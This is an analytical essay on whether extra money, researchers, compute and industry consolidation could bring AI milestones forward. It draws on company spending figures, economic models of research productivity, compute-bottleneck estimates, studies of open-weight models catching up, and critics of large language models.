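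Few organisations can now train the largest models. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it exhaustively reviewed Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance because they had enough hardware. All seven are companies, which fits the claim that universities have fallen behind at the largest scale. The list is incomplete, since it omits Anthropic, which probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s by the end of 2025. Universities can still work on ideas that need less compute, and the list doesn't show how much those ideas matter.

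### What the spending figures measure

The hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 70% in 2025, and they told investors to expect similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry is spending at an annual rate of nearly $1 trillion, almost 1% of gross world product. Capital spending shows how fast companies are building, but only part of it supports research, because the same data centres are also used to answer customers' questions and choose advertisements on social media.

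Anthropic filed its share-offering prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion between its founding and the end of June, and it still held $131.7 billion, or 93% of that amount, in cash and short-term investments. The amount raised shows how much investors are willing to risk, but most of it had not yet paid for any compute or research.

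Actual spending is a better guide. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and $7.3 billion in all of 2025. Spending therefore rose nearly fourfold in a year, much faster than the hyperscalers' capital budgets. Anthropic could afford this partly because its first-half revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion. A successful model brings in money for more compute, which may help produce the next successful model. Universities have no comparable source of income, and this is the strongest reason to believe premise 2.

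Only part of that compute goes into research. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models and $2.7 billion on running them for customers, out of total costs of $9.7 billion. Epoch AI based these estimates on press reports and considers them somewhat speculative, but the two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion, close to the $7.3 billion in the prospectus. If the split is right, about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went into developing new models, and a forecast that counted all of it as research would overstate research spending on compute by more than half.

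The largest figures in the news are for future commitments, and they differ because they count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two of them. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus. MarketWatch arrived at $807 billion by including spending that might never happen. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives a third figure, $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Any of these sums would buy an enormous amount of compute, but none measures how much Anthropic has now, and money spent in the 2040s can't bring forward a milestone that arrives in 2028.

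Adding up several companies' figures can also count the same money more than once. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest $20 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). If Amazon's investment pays for Anthropic's cloud bill, and Amazon then uses that income to build data centres, the same dollar can appear as capital raised, as compute spending and as capital expenditure, though it buys only one lot of chips.

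Anthropic gives a different reason for concentration. According to Daily Sabah, it argues that making AI less dangerous requires a smaller group of people to hold the money and the control. A company could accept this safety argument and still want AI to arrive later.

### Researchers and their pay

Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). This is more than a fivefold increase in 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. The figure includes employees in sales, law and finance, so it is an upper limit on the number of researchers. The workforce still grew more slowly than compute spending, so the amount of compute per employee rose.

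Anthropic's employees are extremely well paid. Each costs the company more than $100,000 a month, or over $1.2 million a year, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). Many also own shares worth far more than that. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. *Mỹ*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports estimates that at that price about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in shares, and about 600 held more than $100 million. Very few employees have left, and the founder of the firm that made the estimates thinks this is because they know how much they would give up.

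High pay is good evidence that companies value AI researchers, and it helps a rich company keep its research group together, but it is much weaker evidence that the world has more of these researchers. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta. When someone accepts such an offer, Meta gains a researcher, often from a rival. This brings the date closer only if the researcher gets more done at Meta, perhaps because it has more compute, or if the prospect of such pay eventually draws more people into the field. Newcomers may need years of training, so high pay might do little to increase the number of skilled researchers before the earliest predicted dates.

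## How much faster does research go with more money and people?

Research rarely speeds up in proportion to its budget, even when the money brings new people and chips into the field. Economists usually calculate the effect with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the form that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI, it is:

A' = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

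A is the level of technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, and A' is the speed at which it rises. R is research effort, which combines people and compute, and δ is a constant. The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much faster A rises with extra effort when many people work at once. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The earlier example x' = L√x has the same form, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5.

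### Duplicated work

Doubling the effort doubles the speed of research if λ is 1 and less than doubles it if λ is below 1, for instance because two teams unknowingly run the same experiment. Suppose, leaving β aside, that a milestone is ten years away at the present level of effort. With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the speed by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the milestone takes about seven years. With λ = 1, it takes five. Reaching it in five years with λ = 0.5 would require four times the effort.

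Nobody has measured λ well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that economists have reached no consensus on its value. The paper uses 1 in its main calculations and 0.75 as a check, and mentions a model in which λ could exceed 1 because researchers benefit from having more colleagues.

They are comfortable with 1 partly because they measure research effort, R, as spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. If a company has already hired the best people and has to take less able ones, it pays the newcomers less, so the newcomers already count for less in R.

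AI budgets need a similar correction, because money that only pushes up prices adds no research effort. If a company doubles its research spending while researchers and chips become 30% more expensive, its effort rises by 54%. With λ = 0.5, that speeds up research by only 24%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody has a suitable price index for AI research, where the cost of computing falls rapidly but wages do not.

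### Ideas that get harder to find

The best evidence on β comes from computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a steady growth rate of around 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and found that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If researchers had stayed equally productive, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too, but it hardly changed. Other ways of counting the spending give increases from 8-fold to 26-fold.

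If λ is 1, these figures imply a β of about 0.19. Each doubling of chip density required about 14% more effort than the one before, which compounds to an 18-fold increase over 21 or 22 doublings.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the areas they studied. The productivity of research on crop yields fell by about 5% a year. In a large sample of American companies, research productivity declined in more than 85% of cases. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth it produces has slowed. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study that extended the finding beyond the United States.

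Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, objects to the word "harder". Chips are now tens of millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so each doubling adds tens of millions of times as many transistors as it did then. The commentary argues that needing some 20 times as many researchers for a doubling is therefore hardly surprising.

The commentary is right about the word, and Bloom and colleagues themselves say a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. When β is between 0 and 1, as A rises, each researcher adds more to it in absolute terms but a smaller percentage. The percentage matters more for the singularity, because an acceleration requires the growth rate to rise.

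AI software seems to be a much harder field than chips by this measure. When technology and research effort both grow steadily, the ratio λ/β is the number of doublings in technology that each doubling of effort supports. For chips it is about five. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about one for AI, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Tadepalli collects other estimates, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. So doubling algorithmic efficiency has taken roughly twice the research effort, while doubling chip technology has taken 14% more.

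The ratio of λ to β doesn't show whether AI ideas are running out quickly or AI researchers are duplicating a lot of work, because it is the same when both values are 1 as when both are 0.5. AI companies have expanded within a few years, while the chip industry took four decades, so duplication may explain part of the difference.

Adding β back into the ten-year example makes the milestone take longer, but extra effort still saves the same fraction of the time, because later ideas are harder for large and small groups alike. If λ = 1 and effort would otherwise have stayed constant, doubling it still halves the wait.

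### Researchers without compute

So far R has been a single quantity, but a company needs both people and machines to produce it. A researcher usually has to train a model to test an idea for a better training method. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models.

How much extra researchers can do without extra compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If K is experimental compute, L is the number of researchers and the two have equal weight, the usual formula is:

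R = (½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

In a simple example, K and L start at 1, so R is also 1, and the number of researchers then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, and R becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If σ is 2, the exponents are ½, and R becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.16)², or about 4.3.

| σ | Research effort with ten times the researchers | A ten-year wait becomes (λ = 1) | A ten-year wait becomes (λ = 0.5) |
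|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.5 years | 7.4 years |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.3 years | 4.8 years |

When σ is below 1, compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve. At σ = 0.5, for example, even an unlimited number could at most double research effort. When σ is above 1, there is no such ceiling, because people can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run.

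If compute and the number of researchers both rise tenfold, research effort rises tenfold whatever σ is. A company that can pay for both therefore avoids the problem faced by a university that can hire researchers but can't afford chips.

### Four developers and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. The more easily a company can replace people with compute, the more it should increase its compute per person in response, and σ measures the size of that response. If σ is 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 20% more compute per employee.

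They did the calculation in two ways. In the raw-compute version, researchers need a certain number of computations, whatever the size of their models. In the frontier-experiments version, they need experiments close in size to the company's best models, so the same amount of compute allows fewer experiments as the models grow.

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
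| All 27 observations (one company in one year) | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| A different way of calculating the price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the frontier-experiments estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that people can't replace compute at all. The raw-compute version implies that they can replace it very easily.

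The answers differ because the price of a computation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If computations become ten times cheaper but the largest models come to need 1,000 times as many, a frontier experiment costs 100 times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. If we count computations, compute was getting cheaper and companies were buying far more of it, as they would if it could replace staff. If we count frontier experiments instead, compute was getting more expensive and still taking up more of their budgets, as it would if they couldn't do without it.

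There is a good argument for the frontier-experiments version. If the raw-compute version were right, accounting for the size of the company's training runs should not change σ, but it changes σ enormously. The raw-compute result is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but using the different price of compute lowers σ from 2.58 to below 1, at 0.89.

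The frontier-experiments version has the weaker data, however. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. A higher ratio throughout would give the same σ, but they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years. The 90% estimate for OpenAI's experiments in the same year suggests that the news report used a very different definition or was mistaken. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

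Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Other forecasters have to assume a value, and Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, for how easily one research task can replace another, which is a closely related quantity. If 0.61 also held for researchers and experimental compute, ten times as many researchers would multiply research effort by about 2.1.

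### Gains that appear only at scale

Researchers could get around a shortage of compute if small experiments revealed what works in large models. Learning from models a thousandth the size of frontier models would allow a thousand times as many experiments, but each experiment would still need more compute as frontier models grew, so researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

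Some evidence suggests that small experiments miss much of the gain from better algorithms. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of these gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Even with other researchers' estimates for innovations they couldn't test, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

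They traced most of the missing progress to two changes that become more valuable as models grow. The larger one was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level. The other change was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training text.

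| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 levels of compute |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

Counted in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain. A developer limited to a millionth of the compute would have gained much less. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms improved by an estimated factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would deliver in ten years.

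The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from experiments whose largest models had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. A 6.5-fold gap from the earlier estimate is also unexplained. The study covers nothing after 2023, so it provides little evidence about newer methods such as training models to reason at length. But the small-scale comparison doesn't depend on the extrapolation, and it is enough to show that a method's value can grow with the amount of compute used.

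This supports the frontier-experiments version of σ. A team with little compute could invent something as important as the Transformer, test it on a small model and see only a modest gain. Extra researchers would add little unless they also had enough compute to test their ideas on larger models.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing. If T then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. Under these assumptions, a company that hired researchers without expanding its training runs would eventually be paying for discoveries it couldn't use.

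They also offer a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they knew compute was growing quickly and looked for methods to suit it. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of improvement, and might find more than the record suggests. Nobody has tested this, since compute has grown throughout the period.

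Scale also makes A hard to measure. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of increasingly large models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. The estimates of λ/β for AI rely on such measurements, so the apparent contrast with chips may be partly due to the choice of baseline.

### Adding people to a late project

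Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and larger groups are harder to coordinate. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while twenty form 190. In the growth equation, λ would be below zero for a while, because more effort would slow the work.

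Brooks's law, which Brooks himself called an outrageous oversimplification, fits a single project with a close deadline and tightly connected parts, such as the last few weeks before a large training run. It fits AI research as a whole less well, because separate teams can run many experiments side by side, and over several years most newcomers do enough work to make up for the time spent training them. Bloom and colleagues similarly expect more duplication if the amount of research doubles within a year than if it grows gradually.

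AI companies hire fast enough for this to matter. Anthropic's workforce has been growing about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, even if nobody leaves, 63% of the staff at any time have been there for less than a year. Brooks's law is therefore a good reason to expect disappointing results in the first months after a hiring spree, but not to think that extra researchers never help. It applies much less to spending on chips, which don't need training from experienced researchers, and perhaps less to AI systems that work as researchers.

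### How much time does extra money save?

The ten-year example assumed that research effort would stay level without the extra money. But effort has been growing very quickly, so a one-off increase helps much less. In the growth equation, a milestone arrives when R^λ, added up over time, reaches a fixed total. If effort triples every year, most of that total accumulates near the end. Doubling effort then brings the milestone forward by only about seven and a half months, because effort would have doubled in that time anyway.

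The table shows how much sooner a milestone arrives if effort doubles today and stays twice as high as it would otherwise have been. In each range, the lower figure is for λ = 0.5 and the higher for λ = 1.

| Without the extra money, research effort would | Time saved if the milestone is 10 years away | Time saved if it is 3 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Stay level | 2.9 to 5 years | 11 to 18 months |
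| Grow by 20% a year | 2.1 to 3 years | 10 to 16 months |
| Triple every year | About 7.5 months | 6 to 7 months |

The bottom row is closest to the recent past. It assumes that the money buys researchers and compute in equal proportion without raising their prices. If a company doubles only its researchers, effort rises by a factor of 1.33 at σ = 0.5 and 1.46 at σ = 2, so a milestone ten years away arrives three or four months sooner. If σ is zero, doubling only the researchers saves no time. Doubling spending on training runs saves about as much time as doubling both researchers and compute. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so doubling it saves six months.

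Ten times the effort would save only about two years on the ten-year milestone and between one and a half and two years on the three-year one. As long as resources keep growing at their recent pace, extra money plausibly saves between zero and two years, at roughly half a year per doubling.

The money that keeps research effort growing saves far more time. If effort stopped tripling and stayed at today's level, and AI systems gave no help, the milestone that was three years away would take nearly 8 years with λ = 0.5 and about 24 years with λ = 1.

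## Does it help to pool resources in a few large firms?

Suppose five firms with equal shares of the world's AI researchers and compute merge into one. How much sooner the merged firm reaches a milestone depends mainly on how quickly the five separate firms would have learned one another's results.

### The advantages and costs of size

A merged firm can run experiments too large for any of the five alone. That matters because some methods, such as the Transformer, show most of their value only in large models.

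This is an argument for firms above some minimum size, not necessarily for a single firm. Suppose an important experiment needs all the compute the five firms have between them. If compute grows fourfold a year, each firm must wait 14 months to run it alone. But if the experiment needs only a fifth of the total, each firm can run it today, and merging saves no time.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, produced many of the best-known advances. These include modern language models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That fits the argument for scale, but companies with the most compute can also afford the best researchers, so we can't tell from this record whether compute or talent mattered more.

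The other advantage of merging is that the combined firm can pay for a discovery once instead of five times. Rivals keep their results secret, so one company may spend months on a method that another already knows doesn't work.

However, large organisations tend to need more layers of approval, and a firm without rivals has less reason to hurry. If it also keeps its methods secret, nobody outside can improve on them. A single management may also be too cautious. Epoch AI suggests that companies with very large training runs tend to stick to proven methods because a failed run costs them more. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far less compute, had a stronger reason to look for savings and developed a cheaper way of training models by trial and error.

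### Five firms or one?

If the duplication parameter λ is 0.5, research speed rises with the square root of effort. Each of five firms with a fifth of the total effort then moves at √0.2, or about 45%, of the merged firm's speed. Their speeds add up to 2.24 times the merged firm's, but much of that is duplicated work. If the five firms' findings together matched the merged firm's exactly, and every result leaked immediately, the five would keep pace with the merged firm, apart from the extra time and compute they spent training separate models.

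In reality, each firm's results leak to the others after a delay. At any time, a firm knows everything the field had found up to one delay ago, plus what it has found itself since. Assuming research effort triples every year, the table shows how much later the separate firms reach a milestone that the merged firm would reach in three years.

| Time before rivals learn a result | Extra wait with five separate firms |
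|---|---|
| None | Almost none |
| 4 months | About 2 months |
| 8 months | About 4 months |
| 12 months | About 6 months |
| They never learn it | About 15 months |

Even complete secrecy adds only 15 months, because each small firm's research effort soon grows to match what the merged firm had at the start. If effort stayed constant, secrecy would extend the three years to almost seven.

The merged firm might do better than this if its managers coordinated the work well. If they stopped the five groups from ever repeating one another's work, the firm would move 2.24 times as fast and reach the milestone about 13 months sooner. No real organisation could prevent all repetition, and some is useful because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes.

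Poor management could just as easily cancel the gain from merging. With a four-month leak, a merged firm that lost 11% of its speed to bureaucracy would finish no sooner than the five separate firms.

### How fast do ideas spread?

The best available measure of leakage is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps control of the files and usually sells access. Epoch AI compares the two on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

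The lag varies a lot around the average. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI introduced the approach. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others work out what it did and catch up.

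Rivals can start copying as soon as they know something is possible, even if the inventor publishes few details. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release.

The four-month lag is an imperfect measure of how fast ideas spread, and the true delay may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions the models' developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But that comparison may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting services that can make them perform worse. The lag is also measured from a model's release, and the company may have made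 the underlying discovery long before.

Developers can also do some of their catching up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This lets them copy abilities without learning how the original company produced them. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold. The lag can therefore be short even when companies keep their methods secret.

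Lack of compute causes an error in the opposite direction. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company in their position may understand a new method months before it can afford the compute to use it, and a large training run might then take another three months. Firms with equal resources, like the five in the example, should catch up sooner.

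For important methods, a delay of four to twelve months seems more realistic than instant leaks or complete secrecy. In the example, merging would then save two to six months, minus any time lost to slower management.

### What the money bought Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

The table below compares what three companies have achieved with different amounts of money and compute. The training compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

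| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | 144–154 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | 146–158 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | 143–152 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | Unknown | 155.1 | 151–164 |

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024. Its Grok 4 model scored the same as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, so xAI had roughly caught up with the leaders in about two years. A month later, GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training compute. If these estimates are roughly right, extra compute made up for some weaknesses in xAI's methods but didn't give it a lasting lead.

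xAI has come close again since. In August 2026, after SpaceX had bought the company, its Grok 4.6 drew level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one index, as iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) reports. But on 10 November Musk admitted that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. He expected Grok 5 to surpass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Anthropic had released a stronger model the day before he spoke.

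DeepSeek came within a point of Grok 4 using less than a hundredth of its training compute. But DeepSeek had five more months to learn from everyone else, and it may have learned partly by distillation, as Anthropic has alleged. The training compute figures also exclude the experiments that led to the final run, so DeepSeek's whole research programme was not a hundred times cheaper than xAI's.

DeepSeek still trails the leading competition despite its low costs. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several tests. On 17 August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison reported a score equivalent to 53 for the latest version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 5 had scored 61 earlier that month. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 57.

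Meta used its money to try to return to the frontier of AI, mostly by hiring. In 2025 it recruited Alexandr Wang through a $14.3 billion deal with his company, Scale AI, and offered some engineers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Newsmax's *Meta Unveils Superintelligence's 1st AI Model* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *Meta και Ζούκερμπεργκ παρουσιάζουν το Muse Spark* reports that Meta hired more than 50 researchers from rivals such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, invested $72 billion in 2025, and might spend as much as $135 billion in 2026.

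The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, behind only three others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, scored 18. Part of the improvement came from switching to reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced in 2024.

In October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56, second to Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both with 53 (Hindustan Times, *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*).

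Scores from different months are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests. By August, Muse Spark's score of 52 had become 43 on the current version of the index, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54, seven points behind Claude Opus 5, so Meta closed most of the remaining gap from August to October. An index can also make progress look broader than it is. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, Artificial Analysis found that one test accounted for more of the improvement than any other.

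Meta's campaign, which took it from far behind to second place in little more than a year, is good evidence that a rich company can catch up quickly. But money alone can't explain the change, because Meta was already one of the few companies with enough hardware for the largest training runs when it released the disappointing Llama 4. It then added experienced researchers and, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), took nine months to rebuild its model-development system from the ground up.

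Neither Meta nor xAI gained a clear, lasting lead, and both spent much of their money catching up with other firms. Catching up brings the singularity closer only if they later discover something new, or if the added competition makes the leaders move faster.

### Does hiring from rivals help the whole field?

Hiring from a rival can speed up research by moving people to where there is more compute, even though it adds nobody to the field. Suppose a firm's research effort is the square root of the product of its compute and its number of researchers, a case where σ equals 1. One firm has one unit of compute and four researchers, and another has four units and one researcher. Each produces an effort of 2, for a total of 4. If three researchers move to the firm with more compute, the efforts become 1 and 4, and the total rises by 25%.

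The gain comes entirely from the firms starting with different amounts of compute per researcher. If those amounts are already equal, moving people between the firms slightly reduces the total, even before counting the time lost settling into a new job.

Hiring also spreads ideas. Someone who has spent two years at OpenAI knows which approaches failed there, which can save a new employer months of work without taking the knowledge away from OpenAI. In the example of the five firms, merging would remove the delay before rivals learn a result. Frequent moves between firms already shorten that delay, so they weaken the case for merging.

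Epoch AI notes that people move in both directions between companies with a lot of compute and companies with little. But richer companies can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. These moves therefore probably favour the companies that are already ahead, although some of their knowledge spreads to companies with less compute.

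Meta's recruits seem to have helped Meta without crippling the companies they left. Anthropic and OpenAI were still ahead of Meta in August 2026, more than a year after its hiring campaign began. Nobody can tell how much further they would have got if those researchers had stayed, so this is only weak evidence that the field gained overall.

### One project or several?

A single AGI project for all Western countries would be the most extreme form of pooling. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It argues that combining everyone's compute would speed the project up, but more bureaucracy and less innovation would slow it down. The note doesn't try to estimate these effects and concludes that the overall result is unclear.

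Pooling is most likely to make a large difference if AGI needs one enormous training run, the case in which Berg and Ho estimated a gain of about two years. Discoveries can leak between separate firms, but those firms have no easy substitute for pooling their chips, because two firms can't use the same chip at once. If progress depends mostly on finding better methods, the gain from merging is closer to the few months in the five-firm example, and bad management could easily cancel it.

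In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models were tied at 62 on the Intelligence Index, except that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 pulled ahead at its most expensive setting. These close scores don't settle whether pooling resources would help. They could mean that the companies are wasting effort by each working out the same things, or that ideas already spread so quickly that a merger would add little.

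A merged project might also lack the pressure that makes companies hurry, though some rivalry would remain between its teams and with China. After hiring heavily, Mark Zuckerberg split Meta's superintelligence group into four smaller units. According to HuffPost Greece, he said that small, agile teams make breakthroughs more readily than large, complicated organisations. That counts against putting every researcher under one management, though a large company can give small teams far more compute than a small one can.

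Forethought disagrees with people who think the cost of training will force the industry into one project, because a market can support two developers if its revenue is more than twice the cost of training. Suppose training AGI costs $100 billion and the finished system brings in $300 billion. Two companies could each spend the $100 billion, split the revenue and make $50 billion apiece. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one, and competition law also discourages monopolies.

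China's response could change the date too. If the West merged its projects, China might merge its own, or try to slow the Western one by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Forethought also points out that a large Western lead would let the merged project slow down before building superintelligence. But if its founders had justified the merger as the way to beat China, slowing down might be politically difficult.

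## What if the missing step is an idea that money cannot buy?

The estimates of what budgets and mergers can do assume that AI research is already heading towards the milestone and only needs to go faster. If AGI requires something that today's methods can't provide, a company could multiply its compute many times and still not reach it. Money would then bring AGI closer only if it helped somebody find the missing idea.

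### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the most sweeping objection. In a Paris lecture on 16 September 2026, covered in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said that large language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun thinks a system also needs a "world model", an internal picture of its surroundings that lets it anticipate what will happen. His alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts the important features of a situation instead of every detail. If someone pushes a glass off a table, JEPA should predict that the glass will fall and probably break, but not where each splinter will land.

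LeCun supports this by comparing the data a language model and a child take in, as reported in Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in a little over 100 terabytes, more than the model.

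The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and children born blind grow up intelligent without any visual data. It also counts against training on text alone, not against spending, since a rich company can train on video too.

According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, LeCun has also said that a language model has gigantic memory and powers of retrieval but does not invent new solutions. This is now hard to defend, because in October 2026 OpenAI released what thezvi, in *AI #189*, described as solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Some of the proofs may contain errors, but a model cannot retrieve a solution that nobody has written. LeCun's point about the physical world still stands, because writing a proof doesn't require knowing how glasses break.

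Gary Marcus's main complaint is about reliability. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, works well as an approximation but gives answers that people often can't fully trust, especially in situations unlike the training data. He wants to combine it with explicit rules and symbols. He has not changed his mind about how far the field has come, and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

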